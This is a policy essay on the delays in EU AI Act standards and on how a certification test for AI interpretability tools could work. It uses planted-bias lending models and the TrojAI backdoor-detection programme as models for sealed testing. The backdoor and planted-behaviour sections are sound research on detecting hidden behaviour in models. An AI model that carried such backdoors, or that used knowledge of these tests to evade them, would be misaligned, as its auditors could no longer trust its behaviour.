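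### Late standards and a faster procedure

JTC 21 is well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. The organisations could publish a draft without the usual Formal Vote if its public enquiry was positive.

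CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as a way to balance timely delivery with inclusiveness, transparency and consensus. The working groups would still see each draft, and the public enquiry would remain open. But when the organisations skip the vote, they plan to address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. A draft with no test for explanations could therefore be published unchanged, even if an expert rightly objected during the enquiry.

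According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the technical board postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request until the working groups have dealt with the comments on the requested standards. A proposal for a standard on faithfulness metrics would have to wait unless its supporters could show that the request already covered it.

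*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were missing. The rules for lending and the other uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. JTC 21 has more time to finish its drafts, but researchers would have to move quickly to validate a metric and get it through a standards process before the rules apply.

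In October 2026, the Commission proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would also clarify the use of common specifications, a back-up when standards are not ready. The Commission could use them to bypass a slow committee, but it would still have to find a validated test for explanations.

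People outside JTC 21 cannot easily find out whether it has considered a test for explanations. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public could not see the agendas and minutes of the committee and its working groups. In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the committee rejected such a test, its reasons would be useful to researchers as well as companies.

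### ETSI's specification and the Code of Practice

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published a technical specification, TS 104 224, *Explicability and transparency of AI processing*. It distinguishes static explicability, which is documentation of a system's purpose, data sources and similar details, from run-time explicability, which relies on records made while the system operates. Someone investigating a refused loan could use both to find out which data the system received and who was responsible for it, but neither would show whether a stated reason for the refusal, such as "debt too high", was the model's real reason. Following the specification does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal.

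The Act covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, in a separate chapter. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for these models by October 2026, and instead pointed developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Following the code does not give a presumption of conformity.

The code's chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models. It lists model organisms among the possible evaluation methods and calls for evaluations to be valid and reproducible, the properties that most need to be shown for interpretability metrics. It also gives transparency into a model's written reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure. But a developer can follow the code without finding a circuit or training a sparse autoencoder. The code also sets no minimum score for faithfulness, so an auditor who receives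 an interpretability result from a developer will need separate evidence that the method works.

### Process requirements or tests

According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the main advantage of EN 18286 is that it turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. An assessor can check whether a provider has a procedure, follows it and keeps records. These checks work in any industry, which matters because the standards are not specific to a sector. Checking processes also avoids writing a bad metric into EU law. If JTC 21 had required circuits to score at least 0.85 for faithfulness, GPT-2's indirect-object circuit would have passed or failed depending on the type of ablation used.

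A provider can follow a process perfectly and still get a false result, just as a bank could address NIST's Measure 2.9 by filing SHAP scores that nobody had tested.

The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is a compromise between these approaches. Napolitano (2026) explains in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the provider must identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. The provider records these choices in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft requires the provider to test both the data and the output, but only recommends testing how the system affects people once it is in use.

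Napolitano objects that companies still decide what counts as fair. Suppose 100 job applicants wear blue shoes and 100 wear red, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. A tool that recommends 30 people from each group selects both groups at the same rate. A tool that recommends 40 qualified blue-shoe applicants and 16 qualified red-shoe applicants selects 80% of the qualified people in each group. Both tools are fair by some definition, and the provider chooses the definition. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, and the people affected have no right to see the bias profile.

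Those criticisms would apply equally to a provider that chose its own metric for explanations. The provider would also have a harder technical problem, because a faithfulness score may not measure faithfulness, whereas recommendations are easy to count.

Even so, JTC 21 could do something similar for explanations now. It could require providers that supply reasons for individual decisions to name a metric, justify it for that model, and fix the settings and tolerance before testing. This would stop providers from trying several metrics and reporting only the best result, and it would let an auditor repeat the test, though it would not validate the metric. The existing metrics are too weak to support a universal pass mark, but that does not justify letting providers supply reasons they have never tested. If the current drafts lack such a requirement, JTC 21 may soon have another chance to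 add one, because it plans to start on the next versions of the fast-tracked standards immediately after publication.

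## What a certification test for an interpretability tool would require

No published standard contains a test for an interpretability tool, so nobody can yet certify one. Several groups of researchers have proposed what to measure, and their proposals overlap considerably, but none includes a pass mark. An auditor can make more progress by asking a narrower question than whether a tool is faithful, such as how often it finds one kind of planted behaviour in one kind of model.

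### What the proposals would measure

The most detailed proposal is the framework by Barez and colleagues, which has five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Each has several candidate metrics. One of the stability metrics shows how much a result depends on the analyst's settings:

$$\frac{\text{highest result} - \text{lowest result}}{\text{average result}}$$

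Zhang and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit at 0.956, 0.644 and 0.906, depending on the ablation. The range of these scores divided by their mean is (0.956 − 0.644)/0.835 = 0.37. Lower is better, but the framework has no limit to compare this number with.

The framework adds specificity to necessity and sufficiency as criteria for causal validity. Specificity is an ablation's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If removing a component lowers a model's score by 3 points on the target and by 1 point on each of two controls, specificity is 3/5 = 0.6. If the researcher instead chose controls that the component doesn't affect, its specificity would be 1.0.

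One part of human interpretability is whether people predict a model's decisions on new cases better with the explanation than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that an unfaithful explanation can also improve these predictions, so a tool needs to do well on the other dimensions too.

Barez and colleagues admit that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies. They also expect results to depend on the task, so a method that excels on factual recall may do badly on reasoning. A standards body that adopted the framework would still have to choose the metrics, set the thresholds and decide how to treat a tool that passes on only four of the five dimensions.

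Lee and colleagues start from the claims that a method produces. They want these to be falsifiable (a test could prove them wrong), reproducible and predictive. "This feature represents financial risk" is hard to refute. "If only the postcode changes from this district to that one, the model will approve at least nine in ten of these refused applications" is easy to check. They rate four families of methods:

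| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which decide using concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three criteria. The researchers rated them by judgement, without a scoring procedure, so another group could reasonably change several of the "maybes". The criteria are more useful as an entry condition for certification. A certifier could refuse to test any tool whose claims make no predictions, because no result could count as an error.

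Lee and colleagues consider prediction the most demanding of the three standards, because two rival interpretations of a neuron, such as "doctors" and "men" in their translation example, can both meet the other two.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), comes closest to a regulator's point of view. It proposes testing explanations in medical devices for consistency under small changes to the input, then for plausibility, fidelity to the model and finally usefulness to clinicians. A scorecard would report the results along with the method's intended use and known failures.

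The researchers tried the first three criteria on a network that finds breast lesions, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Altering the radiation dose or rotating the image noticeably changed the heatmaps, even though the network's accuracy held steady. Of the two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. Because the images were synthetic, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was and could check plausibility against a correct answer, but they did not know which pixels the network had used, which they would need to test fidelity.

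Lago and colleagues' procedure requires an explanation to pass a plausibility test before it goes to human experts. This order is a problem for auditors because a faithful explanation of a flawed model can look implausible. For example, Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick from healthy patients. A heatmap that highlights this information is faithful, but it has low plausibility because it misses the tumour, so the procedure could discard it even though it exposes the flaw. A certification scheme should test fidelity without requiring plausibility first.

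Lago and colleagues state that they set no threshold, and that developers must justify one separately for each application.

Lan and colleagues propose a process for writing the rules, but not the rules themselves. Researchers would use a public platform to post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit in papers, and to debate guidelines based on them. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn everyone following the claim if an assumption turns out to be false. They cite MIAME, a 2001 list of what biologists must report about gene-expression experiments, and GRADE, which doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence. Both help readers judge a study, but neither certifies an instrument. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They say nobody should trust an audit system until people have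 tested and refined it in practice, and theirs has no users yet.

### A test for one narrow claim

A certifier can test the claim "this tool detects planted behaviour X in models of type Y" without a general theory of faithfulness. The example below uses invented results, and no certification body runs such a test.

Let X be a bias against applicants from one district, and let Y be lending models that developers have fine-tuned from one named open-weight language model. A laboratory trains 40 models with the bias and 40 without it. It runs the tool on all 80, and the tool either raises an alarm or doesn't:

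| | Bias planted | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 34 | 4 |
| No alarm | 6 | 36 |

Medicine has standard terms for these results. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines sensitivity as the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity as the share of people without it who test negative. Here sensitivity is 34/40 = 85% and specificity is 36/40 = 90%.

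Another 80 models would give somewhat different numbers. For a proportion $\hat p$ out of $n$ cases, a common 95% interval (the Wilson interval, with $z = 1.96$) is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

This gives intervals of about 71% to 93% for sensitivity and 77% to 96% for specificity. If the pass mark for sensitivity were 80%, the tool would pass with its score of 85%, but its true sensitivity might well be below 80%. The scheme therefore has to state whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach the pass mark. Medical studies of this size are just as uncertain. The EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy*, part of a guide to reporting diagnostic studies, has an example with 46 patients in which a scan's sensitivity was 89%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

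### What an alarm is worth

Half the models in this test have the bias, so 34 of the 38 alarms (89%) are correct. A bank's auditor will rarely work with such a collection. Suppose that 2% of real lending models have the bias. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are biased and the tool flags 17 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.02}{0.85 \times 0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.98} = \frac{17}{17 + 98} \approx 15\%.$$

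The share of flagged models that are biased would be about 6% if sensitivity and specificity were both at the low ends of their intervals, and about 32% if both were at the high ends. A bank that withdrew every flagged model would mostly be withdrawing sound ones. The tool still has some use as a screen, because an alarm raises the chance of bias from 2% to 15%, and the auditor can then check the alarm by changing the postcode on some applications.

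A tool with 85% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 98.3% for half of its alarms to be correct at 2% prevalence. AuditBench could not have measured specificity because it contains no clean models.

### How many models a strong claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to claim a sensitivity of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If the true sensitivity were only 95%, the chance of finding the bias in $n$ planted models in a row would be $0.95^n$. The developer has to make this chance 5% or less:

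$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

The tool therefore needs 59 successes in a row, or 92 successes in 93 attempts if one miss is allowed. Even a tool with a true sensitivity of 99% would get through 59 models without a miss only 55% of the time, so a laboratory that wanted to avoid failing good tools would have to train more models and allow some misses.

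By the same calculation, showing a specificity of 98.3% requires testing more than 170 clean models without a false alarm. The two claims together need at least 230 models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that, in a US government programme on hidden backdoors, even simple image classifiers took five to ten hours each to train on an A100 graphics processor. Language models take much more computation to train. The programme's first round on large language models had only 12 test models. If six of those contained a backdoor, detecting all six would support a claim of only at least 61% sensitivity.

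Testing more models would narrow the intervals but not correct a biased test. FDA makes this point about patients, and recommends choosing them from the population doctors will use the test on. If the laboratory planted every bias with one training recipe, testing 4,000 models could give a very precise result for that recipe but little information about others. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training recipe strongly affects how easily a tool finds the same quirk.

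### A sealed test that has already run

TrojAI is the closest precedent in AI. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the programme in 2020 to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. The test team, which included NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted detectors that estimated the probability that a model contained a backdoor. NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never had access to, using machines with no internet connection.

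Detectors often did better on models the teams had already seen than on new ones, so the sealed models were necessary. Methods that worked on images often failed on text and took significant work to adapt. False alarms were a major problem because detectors flagged ordinary classification errors as trojans, so the test team made its models as accurate as it could.

A test for lending models would need similar care. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves obvious traces. If the 40 clean models had no fine-tuning, a tool could get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. The laboratory should fine-tune the clean models on equally narrow but harmless data.

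Even then, models in the clean group may contain biases that the laboratory did not plant. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural" trojans without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Suppose the tool's developer argues that two of its four false alarms were real biases of this kind. If the laboratory agrees and drops those two models from the clean group, specificity rises from 90% (36/40) to about 95% (36/38). But the 36 models that the tool did not flag might also contain biases, and nobody has rechecked them. The FDA guidance gives special attention to this practice of rechecking only the cases where two methods disagree, which is called discrepant resolution. Before running the tool on any model, the laboratory should determine the status of all 80 by changing postcodes on many applications.

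TrojAI also shows how a scoring rule can distort results. It originally used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes so severely that it favoured detectors that gave probabilities near 0.5. The programme switched to the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how well a detector ranks the models. A certificate also needs a specific alarm threshold, which this measure does not set, because a bank has to know when to investigate.

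### Other conditions for a certificate

The developer has to fix the tool's version and settings before the test, including the alarm threshold, the random seeds and the number of times the tool may query each model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a set of proposed requirements for audits, notes that results are hard to compare when the measures, test conditions or acceptance rules differ. Without fixed settings, a developer could also run twenty configurations and submit the one that scored best by chance.

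Each attempt needs new sealed models, because a developer who resubmits often enough can learn from the scores alone. TrojAI limited how often teams could submit and kept a further holdout set for most rounds. New prompts are not enough if developers can study the models, as they can with MIB, which runs its private prompts on public models.

The laboratory should also compare the tool with simpler alternatives on the same models. A coin toss would get 50% on both measures. A stronger baseline is a script that changes the postcode on a hundred applications and flags the model if its decisions change. If the script found 39 of the 40 biased models, the tool's 34 would not justify buying it, although the tool might still be valuable where nobody knows which input to change. The laboratory could test for that by planting a bias against an unannounced group and requiring the tool to name the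 group.

Another laboratory should repeat the test with models it trained itself. This guards against mistakes in one laboratory's models and against results that depend on one analyst, which is also the purpose of Mahale's filability rule. Where no reference standard exists, the FDA guidance recommends using the term "agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity", because two tests can agree and both be wrong. An auditor who compares two interpretability tools on a bank's real model should also report agreement, since nobody knows that model's true biases.

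The scheme also has to test the people who use the tools. Proficiency testing already does this in US clinical laboratories. CMS (2024), the agency that oversees these laboratories, explains that an approved programme sends each laboratory samples, usually three times a year, and grades the answers. This tests the whole process, including the competence of the staff. In mycology, the study of fungi, the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a score of at least 80% to pass a round. Laboratories that fall short have to train their staff and document what they did to correct the problem. For interpretability, an assessor might receive ten unfamiliar models three times a year and have to classify at least eight correctly. The 80% threshold is a policy choice, but it is workable because the programme's organisers know what is in each sample.

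These programmes also forbid outside help. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center, tells laboratories never to send their test samples elsewhere, even if they normally send patients' specimens to another laboratory for confirmation. A laboratory that sends out a test sample can lose its certificate for at least a year, and its director can lose the right to run any laboratory for two years. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on assessors asking the tool's developer about a sealed model.

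A certificate should lapse when the tool changes, or when developers switch to a different base model for their lending models. Further training may also stop the tool from working, even when the base model stays the same, so the scheme would need to define which updates are small enough to ignore.

Finally, the certificate has to state its scope, because a broad average can hide a poor result. In the chest X-ray study by Elangovan and Ting, switching attribution methods lowered one network's overlap score from 0.767 to 0.725 on images of lung opacity, but from 0.720 to 0.404 on images of COVID-19. For the lending example, a certificate might read: "Version 2.1, with the attached settings, flagged 34 of 40 models with a planted district bias and 4 of 40 models without one. All 80 were fine-tuned from the named base model. We did not test biases that arise naturally or check the tool's explanation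 of how a model produces the bias."

### Whether to certify now

The main danger is false assurance. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which interprets DNA evidence, and finds a gap between what the auditing standards require and what a good audit needs. It warns that poorly designed standards can lend credibility to inadequate audits. An interpretability vendor could advertise its tool as certified, and a bank might then believe every reason the tool gave for a refused loan.

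The narrow wording above only helps banks that read it, and some may see only the logo. The scheme should therefore forbid vendors from advertising the certificate without the error rates and the scope. It should also require them to state what share of alarms would be correct at a realistic prevalence. A vendor would much rather print "85% sensitivity" than "about 15% of alarms are correct", but a loan department needs the second figure.

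Developers would also tune their tools to the test. Sealed models would prevent them from memorising the answers, but they could still specialise in the kind of bias the laboratory plants. A narrow certificate would limit this problem, because a tool certified only for finding planted district biases would still be accurately described if it specialised in them and found them reliably. The laboratory could also keep one training recipe secret and report the results on it separately. A large drop in performance would show that much of the tool's success depended on familiar recipes.

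Another objection is that the field is too young, and that a standard would lock in today's methods. Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. A detection test can go further by not specifying a method, so a sparse autoencoder, a probe and an agent that only chats with the model could all be tested. Developers could switch to an entirely different technique and repeat the same test.

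The test could still become outdated. Medical regulators face this problem too. CMS and the CDC, the US public health agency, revised the rules for proficiency testing to cover newer technologies and the substances that laboratories now measure (CMS and CDC, 2022). AI changes faster than blood tests do, so certificates would need short expiry dates, and laboratories would need to keep planting new behaviours in current models.

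The hardest problem, which narrow certificates do not solve, is that nobody knows how well success on planted biases predicts success on natural ones. A certifier can only state this limit. This is a good reason to start with several rounds of sealed testing in which laboratories publish every tool's error rates but certify none. The rounds would show whether the laboratories' results agree and whether any tool beats the postcode script. Investigators who later find a natural bias in a real lending model could add that model to the collection as a test case whose correct answer does not depend on how someone planted the bias.
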